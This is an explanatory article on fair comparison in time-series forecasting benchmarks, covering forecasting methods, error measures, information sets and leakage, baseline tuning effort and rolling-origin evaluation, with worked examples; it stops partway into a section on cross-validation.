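# Fair comparison in time-series forecasting benchmarks: giving different methods the same information and history

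## Forecasting methods, forecasting tasks and how they are scored

Time-series forecasting means estimating future values of a quantity from a record of its past, such as next month's sales from earlier sales, or tomorrow's electricity demand from hourly demand over the past few weeks. The record is called a time series, a sequence of numbers at regular time intervals. Organisations use these forecasts to plan stock, staffing and energy supply.

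Researchers compare forecasting methods on benchmarks, which are collections of series with a fixed scoring rule and, usually, a public leaderboard. In *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, Sikder and Pillutla (2026) counted 128 entries on GIFT-Eval, the busiest of these leaderboards, in September 2026. The methods range from rules a person can apply by hand to neural networks with billions of parameters. They also differ in the inputs they can accept, which makes rankings harder to interpret.

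### The forecasting task

The forecast origin, or cutoff, is the last time point whose data the forecaster may use, and the horizon is the number of future steps to predict. With origin $T$ and horizon $H$, a forecaster has the values $y_1, \dots, y_T$ and must predict $y_{T+1}, \dots, y_{T+H}$. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) has 100 tasks, each of which fixes a dataset, a horizon, one or more origins, the columns to predict and an error measure. The horizons follow ordinary use, such as 168 steps (one week) for hourly energy demand and 30 steps for daily retail sales. A task may also supply covariates, which are variables other than the target that help to forecast it, such as a schedule of promotions.

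A point forecast gives one number for each future step. A quantile forecast gives a number that the outcome should fall at or below with a given probability, such as nine times in ten at level 0.9. Several quantiles together describe how uncertain the forecast is. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) describes a Google model that returns nine quantiles for every step, from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

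### The families of methods

The simplest methods have no parameters. A naive forecast repeats the last observed value, and a seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from one season earlier, so the forecast for next January is last January's value. According to the textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit*, the seasonal rule is optimal when each value equals the value one season before plus random noise. These rules can be hard to beat. In *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) simulated a random walk, a series in which each value is the previous one plus noise. The naive forecast had a root mean squared error of 0.96, compared with 0.98 for a neural network and 1.01 for a random forest. If a paper leaves out the naive forecast, a useless model can therefore appear to be a good one.

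Exponential smoothing and ARIMA estimate a handful of parameters from a single series. Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) describe both in *t0*. Exponential smoothing averages past values with weights that shrink exponentially with age, and it can include separate components for trend and season. ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) first takes differences between consecutive values, which removes trend, and then predicts the next difference from earlier differences and earlier errors. Software now picks the exact form, though a person still has to supply the length of the season. For example, the automatic ARIMA used in *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) searches over combinations of these terms and keeps the one that best balances fit and size.

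Both methods produce local models, meaning that the forecaster fits a separate model to each series. A global model is fitted to many series at once, so a pattern in one series can inform the forecast of another. Gradient-boosted trees, usually built with LightGBM, CatBoost or XGBoost, are commonly trained as global models. They need a table as input, so the forecaster turns each series into rows of past values, calendar features and covariates. Most of the top entries in the M5 forecasting competition of 2020 used them. Neural networks such as DeepAR, PatchTST and the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) also learn from a whole dataset and need less manual preparation, but the forecaster has to retrain them for each new dataset.

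A time-series foundation model removes that last step. Its developers pretrain a large network once, on many series from many sources, and users then apply it to new series. The forecasting is zero-shot if neither the series nor its dataset was used in training. TimesFM-3, which Google released on 31 August 2026, has about 330 million parameters and was trained on a corpus of more than a trillion time points. *Timestral* (Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of models from the company Mistral with 5 to 209 million parameters. Other current models are Chronos-2, Toto 2.0, TiRex-2 and t0-gamma.

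A general-purpose language model can also forecast if the prompt includes the series' past values. One template in *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026) describes the task and its background, then lists the history as pairs of timestamp and value. The model writes the future values as text. In *Dr-CiK*, Tang, Williams and colleagues (2026) drew 25 continuations for each task from models such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen 3.5, and used the spread of the continuations as the probabilistic forecast.

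It is unsettled how well prompting language models to forecast works. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Numerical Time Series*, prompted two fairly small open models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-26B, and got errors 8.5 and 10 times that of the seasonal naive forecast. Forecasting zero at every step did better, with an error 4.6 times that of the seasonal naive forecast. Results look much better for the larger commercial models in *ChronoScribe* (2026), which include GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 had a symmetric percentage error of 50.9%, against 69.7% for TimesFM. But that study concerns forecasting from written instructions, which TimesFM cannot read, so the gap may reflect the difference in input more than forecasting ability.

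### Fitting parameters and reading a context window

Past values can affect a forecast in two ways. They can be training history, which is used to estimate the model's parameters, or part of the context window (also called the lookback), the stretch of past values that the model takes as input when it makes a forecast.

For exponential smoothing, the training history and the forecast input are more or less the same, since one series supplies both the parameters and the level from which the forecast starts. A network like PatchTST may be trained on years of data from every series in the dataset, but each forecast uses only a short recent window. A foundation model in zero-shot use has no training history from the target series at all. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) defines the zero-shot setting as conditioning on the observed history without re-estimating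 any parameter.

Petralia and colleagues treat forecasting a series the model never trained on as approximate Bayesian inference. Pretraining exposes the model to a huge range of processes that could generate a series. Given a new context, the model in effect weights those processes by how plausible they are and averages their continuations, all in a single pass.

Suppose a series has 5,000 past values and the context window holds 512. A foundation model cannot use the other 4,488 values when it forecasts, but a network with the same window that was trained on the full series has parameters that still partly reflect them. Chen and colleagues accept such differences as part of each method's intended use. In their benchmark, the statistical models estimate parameters from everything before each origin, the neural networks learn from a training portion of each dataset, and the foundation models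 run as released. All of them are tested on the same origins and outcomes.

### Error measures

Errors in barrels and errors in euros do not average, so benchmarks divide each error by a yardstick from the same series. The most common result is the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, which Hyndman and Koehler introduced in 2006. For one series,

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\left(|e_1|+|e_2|+\dots+|e_H|\right)/H}{a}$$

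where $e_h$ is the outcome minus the point forecast at step $h$ of the horizon. The numerator is the average error over the horizon. The denominator $a$ is the average error that a seasonal naive forecast would have made within the history:

$$a = \frac{|y_{m+1}-y_1|+|y_{m+2}-y_2|+\dots+|y_T-y_{T-m}|}{T-m}$$

with $m$ the number of steps in a season (12 for monthly data).

Quantile forecasts need a loss that penalises the two directions of error unequally. For level $q$, forecast $f$ and outcome $y$, Shchur and colleagues use

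$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} 2q\,(y-f) & \text{if the outcome is at or above the forecast} \\ 2(1-q)\,(f-y) & \text{if it is below} \end{cases}$$

If a 0.9 quantile forecast is 130 and the outcome is 121, the loss is 2 × 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. If the forecast is 115, the loss is 2 × 0.9 × 6 = 10.8. The second loss is larger because the outcome exceeded the forecast, which should rarely happen at this quantile. The factor of 2 makes the loss at $q = 0.5$ equal to the absolute error. Ebrahim and colleagues leave it out, as do Petralia and colleagues in training, which halves the loss but changes no ranking. Benchmarks average the loss over several quantile levels, and GIFT-Eval publishes a score of this type under the name CRPS (continuous ranked probability score).

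To combine many tasks, fev-bench computes a skill score. With $E_{rj}$ for the error of model $j$ on task $r$, $R$ tasks, and a fixed baseline $\beta$, here the seasonal naive forecast,

$$S_j = 1-\exp\left(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\log\frac{E_{rj}}{E_{r\beta}}\right)$$

This score is one minus the geometric mean of the error ratios, so a task where the model halves the baseline's error cancels one where it doubles it. Shchur and colleagues limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100. A score of 0.4 means an error 40% below the baseline's, and a perfect forecast scores 1.

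The win rate ignores the size of the errors and counts how often a model beats another. With $M$ models, and the bracket $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise,

$$W_j = \frac{1}{R(M-1)}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{k\neq j}\left(\mathbb{1}[E_{rj}<E_{rk}]+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{1}[E_{rj}=E_{rk}]\right)$$

The win rate counts a narrow win the same as a large one. It also depends on which other models are in the pool, as does the average rank, which orders models identically. Sikder and Pillutla replayed the history of four leaderboards and found 43 cases in which two top-ten entries swapped places under such rules, although nobody had rerun either entry. The skill score, by contrast, depends only on the model and the baseline.

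### A worked example

Here are two years of monthly sales for an invented shop.

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 96 | 110 | 118 | 126 | 140 | 152 | 150 | 130 | 120 | 108 | 134 |
| Year 2 | 106 | 100 | 118 | 124 | 136 | 148 | 164 | 160 | 136 | 128 | 114 | 146 |

The forecast origin is December of year 2 and the horizon is three months. The seasonal naive forecast copies the sales from January to March of year 2. A second forecast adds 8 to each copied value to allow for growth, because sales rose by 8 on average from each month of year 1 to the same month of year 2. Actual sales for January to March of year 3 are 121, 102 and 131.

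| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Average error | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 121 | 102 | 131 | | |
| Seasonal naive | 106 | 100 | 118 | (15 + 2 + 13) / 3 = 10 | 10 / 8 = 1.25 |
| With growth | 114 | 108 | 126 | (7 + 6 + 5) / 3 = 6 | 6 / 8 = 0.75 |

The MASE denominator is the average gap between the same months of the two years, which is again 8. The growth forecast's skill score is 1 − 0.75/1.25 = 0.40. Its win rate is 1, and would still be 1 if its MASE were 1.24.

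The seasonal naive forecast itself scores 1.25 rather than 1 because the denominator is computed from past months, and the test months were harder to forecast. GIFT-Eval and several other boards then divide each method's MASE by that of the seasonal naive forecast. They would report 0.60 for the growth forecast, often still labelled "MASE". A denominator based on only twelve differences is also unreliable. In simulated seasonal series of 24 months, Ebrahim and colleagues found that the denominator varied by about a third from one series to the next, compared with 9% for series of 200 months. Ratios between two methods' scores on the same series are much less affected.

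### What the error leaves out

The table below compares the families on fev-bench by their skill scores for point forecasts. The scores in the first five rows come from Shchur and colleagues, and those in the last two from Petralia and colleagues.

| Method | Source of its parameters | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | none | 0% |
| Ensemble of statistical models | each series | 16.4% |
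| TFT (neural network) | the task's training data | 20.5% |
| CatBoost (trees) | the task's training data | 23.7% |
| Chronos-2 (foundation model) | pretraining | 35.5% |
| TimesFM-3 (foundation model) | pretraining | 37.8% |
| Timestral-209M (foundation model) | pretraining | 39.5% |

The methods at the top of this table are far ahead of those in the middle, but the order at the very top is much less certain. By November Timestral stood fourth on fev-bench, and Sikder and Pillutla found no statistically significant difference between it and the models ranked third and fifth. Foundation models also lose to simpler methods on some data. On series that Ebrahim and colleagues generated from a seasonal ARIMA process, automatic ARIMA was 21–24% more accurate than the foundation model TimesFM-3 once the history covered four or more seasons. However, they gave ARIMA the true season length, while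 TimesFM-3 received only the raw numbers.

That caveat applies beyond one simulation. A third forecaster for the shop might know nothing about growth but learn in December that promotions will run in January and March. This forecaster would add 6 to the seasonal naive values in those two months, giving forecasts of 112, 100 and 124. The errors are 9, 2 and 7, which average 6, so the MASE is 0.75, the same as for the growth forecast. The growth forecaster reached that score by making better use of the sales record, while the third forecaster reached it by knowing about the promotions.

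Real models show the same effect, even when the model itself doesn't change. When Tang and colleagues gave Gemini relevant background text along with the numbers, its error (a scaled CRPS) fell from 0.341 to 0.253. When Sikder and Pillutla cut TimesFM-2.5's history to 512 steps, its error rose by 15%. Covariates can also shift a score, as can a pretraining corpus that contains the test series. The score files behind the leaderboards record the errors but none of these settings, so the growth forecast and the promotion forecast would tie on a leaderboard.

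## What it means to give forecasters the same information

To judge whether the shop's growth forecaster and its promotion forecaster were compared fairly, we need to know all the information each one had. This usually includes more than the table of numbers a benchmark provides.

### What a forecaster can draw on

The information set at a forecast origin is everything a forecaster could draw on at that point. It includes the target's own past, which every method uses, though in very different amounts. It can also include other series, which global models learn from in training and some models also take as input when forecasting. Chronos-2, for example, has a cross-learning option that shares information between the series in a batch. *Hopformer* (2026), which presents a new neural forecasting model, switched that option off in its comparison.

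Some covariates are static, such as a shop's location. Others change over time, and the forecaster may know them only up to the forecast origin, such as a competitor's sales, or over the whole horizon, such as public holidays. In fev-bench, 46 of the 100 tasks supply covariates. Shchur and colleagues count 19 tasks with static covariates, 24 with past-only covariates and 30 with covariates known ahead, and some tasks have more than one kind.

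People also give a method information through its settings. The seasonal period, the list of holidays and the choice of which past values go into a tree model's table all carry facts about the world, even though they look like technical options. A pretrained model also has whatever its parameters retain from training. The training data for TimesFM-3 includes Wikipedia page views up to November 2023 and Google search trends up to the end of 2022, according to Ebrahim and colleagues. Such knowledge can change a forecast whether researchers count it as information or as skill.

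Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, define the forecasting task in terms of an information set. For a numerical series, the set holds the past values, the covariates, and any text or other unstructured context, and the forecaster turns these into a probability distribution for the values over the horizon. They count a forecast as admissible only if it depends on nothing outside the set. For example, a shop's forecast made in December can use the promotion schedule for January, because the shop already has the plan, but it can't use January's sales.

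### Equal information and admissible information

Two forecasters have equal information if they draw on the same information set. Information is admissible if it was available at the forecast origin, in the form it had then. Neither property implies the other. The growth forecaster and the promotion forecaster both used admissible information, but not the same information. If a benchmark gives every model the temperatures later recorded on the forecast days, the models share that input, but it is inadmissible because nobody could have had it at the forecast origin.

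An advantage shared by all methods may not cancel out. A method that relies heavily on temperature gains more from perfect knowledge of future temperatures than one that relies on it only a little, so the shared input can change the methods' ranking as well as the size of their errors. *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 54 energy datasets, avoided this by using, for the horizon, the latest weather forecast that was at least nine hours old at the forecast origin.

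Xu and colleagues distinguish two ways a forecaster can receive inadmissible information. In feature leakage, the inputs include information from after the forecast origin. In parametric leakage, the pretraining data included the outcomes, so the model's parameters already contain information about them. Giving every method identical input files does not prevent parametric leakage.

Every entry in a benchmark must therefore be admissible, but how equal the information should be depends on what the comparison is meant to establish.

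### Separating information from method

Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, worked out when more information helps. They consider ideal forecasts, which are derived from the true distribution of the outcome given the information at hand. Let $\mathcal F$ be one information set and $\mathcal G$ a larger one that contains it. Then

$$\mathbb E\,[S(\hat Y_{\mathcal G},Y)]\;\le\;\mathbb E\,[S(\hat Y_{\mathcal F},Y)]$$

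where $S$ is a loss that suits the quantity being forecast, such as absolute error for a median. The two sides are equal only if the extra information leaves the forecast unchanged. The reason is simple: a forecaster with the larger set could always ignore the extra part and issue the old forecast, so the best use of the larger set cannot be worse.

Real methods are not ideal. They use the wrong model, or estimate the right one badly, and extra inputs can make them worse. The expected loss of a method $m$ with information $I$ therefore has two parts,

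$$L(m,I)=L^*(I)+d(m,I)$$

with $L^*(I)$ the lowest loss that any forecaster could reach from $I$, and $d(m,I)$ the amount by which the method falls short of it. If A has information $\mathcal G$ and B has only $\mathcal F$, the gap between them is

$$L(A,\mathcal G)-L(B,\mathcal F)=\big[L^*(\mathcal G)-L^*(\mathcal F)\big]+\big[d(A,\mathcal G)-d(B,\mathcal F)\big]$$

A leaderboard shows only the sum of the two brackets. The first bracket is due to information and cannot be positive, so it can only favour A. The second is due to the methods and can favour either forecaster.

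### Three standards of fairness

Researchers have dealt with this in three ways, often without saying which one they chose.

The strictest standard is to give every method the same numbers and nothing else. If the information really is the same, the first bracket is zero and, as in any controlled experiment, any difference in expected loss comes from what the methods do with their input. Meyer and colleagues ran GIFT-Eval this way for their t0 models, forecasting each series from its own past even where the benchmark had covariates. The result shows which model forecasts better from a series' past alone, which may not be the best model for a retailer who also has a promotion calendar. Even when the input files are identical, methods can still differ in the information they get from pretraining and human settings.

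Under equal access, the organiser offers every method the same information and each uses what it can. A business will not discard data it has because a model cannot use it, and building a method that can use it takes work that deserves credit. *Hopformer* compares existing networks through their own covariate interfaces. All of them use the target's history, but TimeXer and iTransformer take only past covariates, while TiDE also takes values known for the future. The winner of such a comparison made the best use of the available information, but it may be no better at modelling a time series, since its whole lead could come from an input its rivals could not use.

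Someone choosing forecasting software is choosing a complete procedure, including its settings, its training routine and the way it is normally used. Under the standard of ordinary use, researchers therefore run each method as a practitioner would. Ebrahim and colleagues followed this standard when they tuned nothing by hand, left each classical model to its automatic selection, and gave those models the seasonal period, which an analyst would normally know. Such a comparison can show which procedure would have worked better under the stated working conditions, but it cannot explain why or support a general claim about neural networks or statistical models. Researchers must also judge what counts as ordinary, and practices may differ greatly between a large utility and a small shop.

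### Testing methods rather than models

Econometricians have a precise version of the ordinary-use standard. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, proposed tests for the realistic case in which the forecasting model may be wrong. In the working-paper version, Giacomini and White (2003) argue for evaluating the forecasting method, meaning the model together with the estimation procedure and the stretch of data it uses. The same regression fitted to the last five years and to the last twenty would count as two methods.

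The difference shows in the hypothesis being tested. Let $f_t$ and $g_t$ be two models' forecasts of $Y_{t+1}$. The older approach asks whether

$$\mathbb E\big[(Y_{t+1}-f_t(\beta_1^*))^2-(Y_{t+1}-g_t(\beta_2^*))^2\big]=0$$

where $\beta_1^*$ and $\beta_2^*$ are the parameter values that the estimates would approach with unlimited data. Giacomini and White ask instead whether

$$\mathbb E\big[(Y_{t+1}-f_t(\hat\beta_{1t}))^2-(Y_{t+1}-g_t(\hat\beta_{2t}))^2\,\big|\,\mathcal F_t\big]=0$$

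with the estimates $\hat\beta_{1t}$ and $\hat\beta_{2t}$ that the forecaster actually had at time $t$, and given the information $\mathcal F_t$ available then. If this holds, nothing known today helps to predict which forecast will be more accurate.

Under the second hypothesis, a correct model with many parameters and little data to estimate them can forecast worse than a simpler model that is wrong. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, point out that the older kind of test can favour the larger of two models even when the smaller one had the lower error in the sample. Such a result means that the larger model would forecast better if there were enough data to estimate it precisely, so it is of little use to someone who has to forecast now.

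In their own application, Giacomini and White compared three ways of condensing the same 146 monthly US economic variables into forecasts of eight series, at horizons of 1, 6 and 12 months. For the four measures of real activity, Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls uncertain coefficients towards preset values, appeared to do best. A procedure that selects predictors one after another did badly for most variables, and often did worse than naive benchmarks, despite having the same data to choose from. For the four price indexes, none of the three methods could be distinguished from an autoregression, which uses only the series' own past, so the extra variables made no detectable difference.

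*Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* shows that the test's null hypothesis cannot hold when the parameters come from a rolling window of fixed width, the setting the test assumes, and proposes a different procedure. This is a serious problem for the test statistic, but the distinction between a model and a method doesn't depend on that statistic. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* makes a similar distinction. The Diebold-Mariano test, the standard check on whether two sets of forecasts differ in accuracy, was meant for comparing forecasts, but much of the later literature used tests of this type to compare models.

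### Should covariates be left out if one method cannot read them?

The standards conflict most sharply when one method reads covariates and its rival cannot. The argument for leaving the covariates out goes as follows.

1. A ranking of forecasting methods should measure how well each method turns information into forecasts.
2. A method's error also depends on how much information it had.
3. If only one of two methods can read the covariates, their scores differ in both respects at once.
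4. The only inputs that both methods can read are the ones without the covariates.
5. Therefore the two should be compared only without covariates.

Premises 2 to 4 are hard to fault. Holzmann and Eulert's result supports the second premise, at least for forecasters who use their information well, and the third restates the sum of the two bracketed terms.

The usual reply is to dispute the first premise. Being unable to read temperature is a property of the method, just as being slow is, and it puts whoever runs the method at a disadvantage. Taking in information is part of turning it into forecasts. Shchur and colleagues found that pretrained models often lost accuracy by ignoring covariates, and a benchmark without covariates would have hidden this weakness from users and developers.

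If a network is trained with temperature as an input and then run with that input blanked out, the conditions differ from those in training. Its score therefore understates what the same design could do if trained on the target's history alone.

The reply is right that when a user choosing between methods has the temperature data, the method that uses them deserves credit for doing so. But this doesn't show that the method is better at modelling the series, and some users have no temperature data or would have to pay for them. The original argument shows that a comparison without covariates is needed, but not that it should be the only one, because the premises don't rule out a second comparison with covariates.

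### An example with temperature

Suppose two methods, A and B, forecast electricity demand, and only A uses temperature. The temperatures over the forecast horizon are themselves forecasts issued before the forecast origin, so A may use them. The table shows average errors, with A trained separately for each column.

| | Demand history only | Demand history and temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 11 | 8 |
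| Method B | 10 | cannot run |

When only the demand history is available, B's error is 1 lower than A's. Adding temperature forecasts lowers A's error by 3, so for someone who has those forecasts, A's error is 2 lower than B's.

The claim that A is the better forecaster is incomplete unless it states what data A had. The table also doesn't support the claim that B would still be ahead if it could read temperature, because it has no number for that case. Suppose B's developers add a temperature input. The three numbers in the table are consistent with either of two outcomes. B's error could fall to 7, which would make B better in both columns and mean that A led only because B lacked an input. If it fell to 9 instead, B would win on history alone and A would win with temperature, because A gains more from the temperature data, and there would be no single ranking of the two methods.

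A full design therefore runs every method under every information condition it can accept. Obermeier and colleagues did this for several foundation models. The table gives median errors over 17,010 forecasting experiments per model. Each error is the root mean squared error divided by the average size of the observed values.

| Model | Target's past only | With covariates |
|---|---|---|
| Toto-2.0 | 0.564 | cannot read them |
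| Chronos-2 | 0.573 | 0.472 |
| TiRex-2 | 0.586 | 0.474 |
| TimesFM | 0.587 | 0.593 |
| FlowState | 0.611 | cannot read them |

Toto-2.0 and Chronos-2 repeat the pattern of B and A. Toto-2.0 is slightly ahead when both models get only the target's past, but well behind once Chronos-2 also gets weather and calendar data. How much these covariates help also depends on the model. They cut the median error of Chronos-2 by 18% and of TiRex-2 by 19%, but TimesFM did 1% worse with them.

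The benefit of covariates also depends on the series. For wind and solar generation, covariates reduced Chronos-2's error from 0.562 to 0.347, while for household electricity use the error rose from 0.785 to 0.791. A benchmark with more wind and solar series would have shown a larger benefit. When Obermeier and colleagues ranked the models on each of the 54 series, the ranks of Chronos-2 with and without covariates did not differ significantly, so the 18% is not a gain to expect on any given series.

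The same design works for other channels. *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) crosses two lengths of training history (4,096 and 8,192 steps) with two lengths of input (96 and 512), and trains a separate network for each input length. Crossing every channel is rarely practical, because five channels that can each be on or off already require 32 runs per method. A researcher can instead vary only the channel the claim is about and hold the rest fixed.

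### Effort and the strength of the baselines

The person running a comparison can give two methods the same information and still treat them unequally. Tuning, training time and choice of software all affect the score, but they are not part of the information set.

*SynForecast* (2026) compared statistical methods with neural networks and found that a statistical method had the lowest error in nine of ten combinations of data frequency and history length. For hourly data, the seasonal naive forecast beat NHITS, a neural network, when NHITS had trained for 300 steps. After 1,000 steps, their errors were nearly equal (MASE of 1.192 for NHITS and 1.188 for the naive forecast). The earlier gap was therefore largely due to training time rather than the kind of method. *SynForecast* warns against attributing its margins to the class of method, noting that the networks were not tuned, while automatic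 exponential smoothing chose its own form for each series.

More often, the baseline gets too little effort. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), which tests forecasting under interventions, first ran its regression baselines with default settings. Minimal tuning then raised their skill scores by 7 to 9 points but did not change the benchmark's conclusions. The tuned versions were selected on the test data, so they can't serve as proper baselines. But that selection inflates their scores, which makes the check more convincing.

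For their tree models, Obermeier and colleagues searched 250 configurations for each quantile, automatically selected the 50 most useful features, and trained on the full history. XGBoost still had a median error of 0.611, compared with 0.472 for the foundation model Chronos-2, which used covariates but was not trained on the series. Differences in effort therefore cannot easily explain Chronos-2's lead, although the configuration search used at most the last 5,000 time steps of the training data. Extra effort did not always help Chronos-2 either, since fine-tuning it on single series with default settings raised its error to 0.599.

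They also report that the tree and neural baselines on fev-bench ran without covariates, and that GIFT-Eval has no tree models. Part of the twelve-point gap between CatBoost and Chronos-2 on fev-bench may therefore come from covariates that CatBoost did not receive.

An equal budget is hard to define. XGBoost needs a new search for every series, whereas Meyer and colleagues trained t0-alpha once, for 28 hours on four GPUs, and then ran it everywhere without tuning. Researchers can at least report what each method received. *Hopformer* does this by describing its results as a comparison under a controlled budget, which does not reproduce the tuning in each method's original paper.

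Some unfair treatment is easy to miss because the budgets look the same. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that score every method by mean absolute error but train only the proposed method to minimise it, while the competitors minimise squared error. The length of the estimation window can also make a comparison unfair. Rossi and Inoue (2011), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Window Size Choice*, warn that a researcher who repeats a test with several window lengths may find a good result by chance, and propose tests that account for the whole range of lengths.

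The choice of software also affects results. In one set of simulated seasonal series, Ebrahim and colleagues got a MASE of 2.41 from automatic exponential smoothing in a popular Python package and 1.04 from the same method in R. The Python optimiser had settled on a poor value for one parameter. Anyone using only the Python version would have concluded that exponential smoothing fails on such data.

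The choice of baseline also matters. Combinations of statistical methods have long done well in forecasting competitions, so critics object when a study of foundation models includes only single, lightly tuned statistical methods. Ebrahim and colleagues therefore included the average of three classical methods and expected it to be the hardest baseline for TimesFM-3 to beat, but it was an easy one. TimesFM-3 won 27 of the 30 comparisons with the average that showed a significant difference, but only 11 of 20 with automatic ARIMA alone. One member of the combination, the Theta method, failed badly on some seasonal series and made the average less accurate. Two stronger benchmarks added afterwards, an optimised version of Theta and the combination used as a benchmark in the M4 forecasting competition, did no better.

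The best competition entries were harder to beat on real data. Ebrahim and colleagues ran TimesFM-3 on 1,000 monthly series from M4 and compared its errors with those of the leading entrants' submitted forecasts. TimesFM-3 matched the entries ranked fifth to seventh but had larger errors than the top four.

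## Rolling-origin evaluation

The M4 competition gave each series a single forecast origin, so a method's result on a series depends on what happened in the few periods after that date. If sales jumped to a new level in those periods, a poor model that tends to forecast too high could beat a better one. Rolling-origin evaluation reduces this luck by repeating the forecast from several dates and averaging the errors. Most benchmarks now use it, but some of its many settings favour one family of methods over another.

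### The procedure

Armstrong and Grohman described the idea in 1972. Tashman (2000), in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, reviewed the practice and supplied terms that forecasters still use. The steps are:

1. Choose the first origin, the horizon, and the step by which the origin will move.
2. Hide every value after the origin.
3. Forecast the values over the horizon and compare them with the outcomes.
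4. Move the origin forward by one step, which releases the values in between, and forecast again.
5. Stop when too few values remain to fill a horizon, and average the errors.

In benchmark papers, a "window" is one origin and the outcomes scored after it. It is different from the context window that a model takes as input.

Hewamalage and colleagues trace two arguments for rolling-origin evaluation to Tashman. A single origin gives only one error for each step of the horizon, which is too few to judge how accuracy changes further ahead. Those errors may also reflect only one phase of the business cycle.

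The second step is easy to get wrong, because later values can enter through data preparation as well as through training. Hewamalage and colleagues showed this on a simulated random walk, where no method can be expected to beat the naive forecast. They split the series into fast and slow components, forecast each one, and added up the results, using 50 origins and a horizon of 20. The naive forecast had a root mean squared error of 3.46. Their method had an error of 5.65 when they repeated the split at each origin using only past data, but 3.12 when they split the whole series once at the start, because the slow component then contained information about later values. Rescaling a series by its overall minimum and maximum leaks information in the same way.

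All methods also need to be tested from the same origins. On one monthly series in the same paper, the naive forecast had an error of 37.10 from a single origin but 31.23 when the origin rolled forward, because it had more recent values to copy. Comparing one method's rolling-origin score with another's fixed-origin score could therefore show a 16% gain that had nothing to do with the methods.

### Counting the windows

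Suppose a series has 36 monthly values, the first origin is at month 24, and the horizon is 6 months. Moving the origin 6 months at a time gives two windows, while moving it one month at a time gives seven.

| Step | Origins | Months forecast | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24, 30 | 25–30, 31–36 | 2 |
| 4 | 24, 28 | 25–30, 29–34 | 2 |
| 1 | 24, 25, …, 30 | 25–30, 26–31, …, 31–36 | 7 |

In general, for a series of length $N$ with first origin $T_1$, horizon $H$ and step $s$, the number of windows is

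$$W=\left\lfloor\frac{N-T_1-H}{s}\right\rfloor+1$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With a step of 4, the rounding has a side effect: no window reaches months 35 and 36, so those outcomes never count.

Some software keeps forecasting after month 30 with shorter and shorter horizons, until it makes a one-month forecast from month 35. This yields twelve errors for one month ahead but only seven for six months ahead. A plain average of these errors gives more weight to short horizons, which favors methods that are more accurate there.

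### Why overlapping windows are not independent evidence

A step of 1 produces 42 errors in this example, compared with 12 for a step of 6, but both designs use the same 12 outcomes. With a step of 1, month 25 enters the average once, while months 30 and 31 each enter it six times. An unusual month 30 therefore has a weight of 1/7 instead of 1/12.

How much the extra windows help depends on how similar the errors for the same month are from different origins. Suppose first that they are identical, because each error comes from a shock nobody could have foreseen, and that different months are unrelated. Let the variance of a single month's absolute error be $\sigma^2$. The average then has variance

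$$\frac{\sigma^2}{12}\approx 0.083\,\sigma^2 \quad\text{with a step of 6,}\qquad \frac{2\,(1^2+2^2+\dots+6^2)}{42^2}\,\sigma^2\approx 0.103\,\sigma^2 \quad\text{with a step of 1.}$$

In this case the seven overlapping windows are slightly worse than the two separate ones, because they use the same 12 errors but weight them unevenly. At the other extreme, if errors for the same month from different origins were unrelated, the variance with a step of 1 would be $\sigma^2/42$, about $0.024\,\sigma^2$. Real forecasts fall between these extremes. Moving the origin in small steps is usually worth doing if it takes little computing time, but seven overlapping windows provide less evidence than seven separate trials.

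The difference is much larger in the benchmarks that most papers on long-horizon neural networks use. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026), a survey and code audit of small forecasting models, describes the usual set-up, in which the window moves one time step at a time. The ETT datasets, which record the loads and oil temperatures of electricity transformers, have a test period of four months, or 2,880 hours. At a horizon of 720 hours, this gives 2,161 windows, but only four fit without overlapping.

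A test of whether two methods differ has to allow for this. Let $d_t$ be the difference between the two methods' losses at origin $t$, $\bar d$ its average, and $P$ the number of origins. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, give the usual statistic, which in this notation is

$$z=\frac{\sqrt{P}\,\bar d}{\hat\sigma},\qquad \hat\sigma^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{i=1}^{q-1}\left(1-\frac{i}{q}\right)\hat\gamma_i$$

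Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences, $\hat\gamma_i$ is their covariance with the differences $i$ origins earlier, and $q$ is the number of earlier origins the correction includes. If windows are unrelated, the covariances are close to zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary one. If neighbouring windows share outcomes, the covariances are usually positive, so $\hat\sigma$ grows and $z$ shrinks. A researcher who leaves out the sum will tend to find significant differences too often. The correction needs many origins to estimate the covariances, and seven would not be enough.

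### When shuffled cross-validation is defensible

In most of machine learning, researchers estimate a model's error by k-fold cross-validation. They randomly split the data into, say, ten groups, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each group has been the test set once. This uses every observation for both training and testing, which is valuable when data are scarce.

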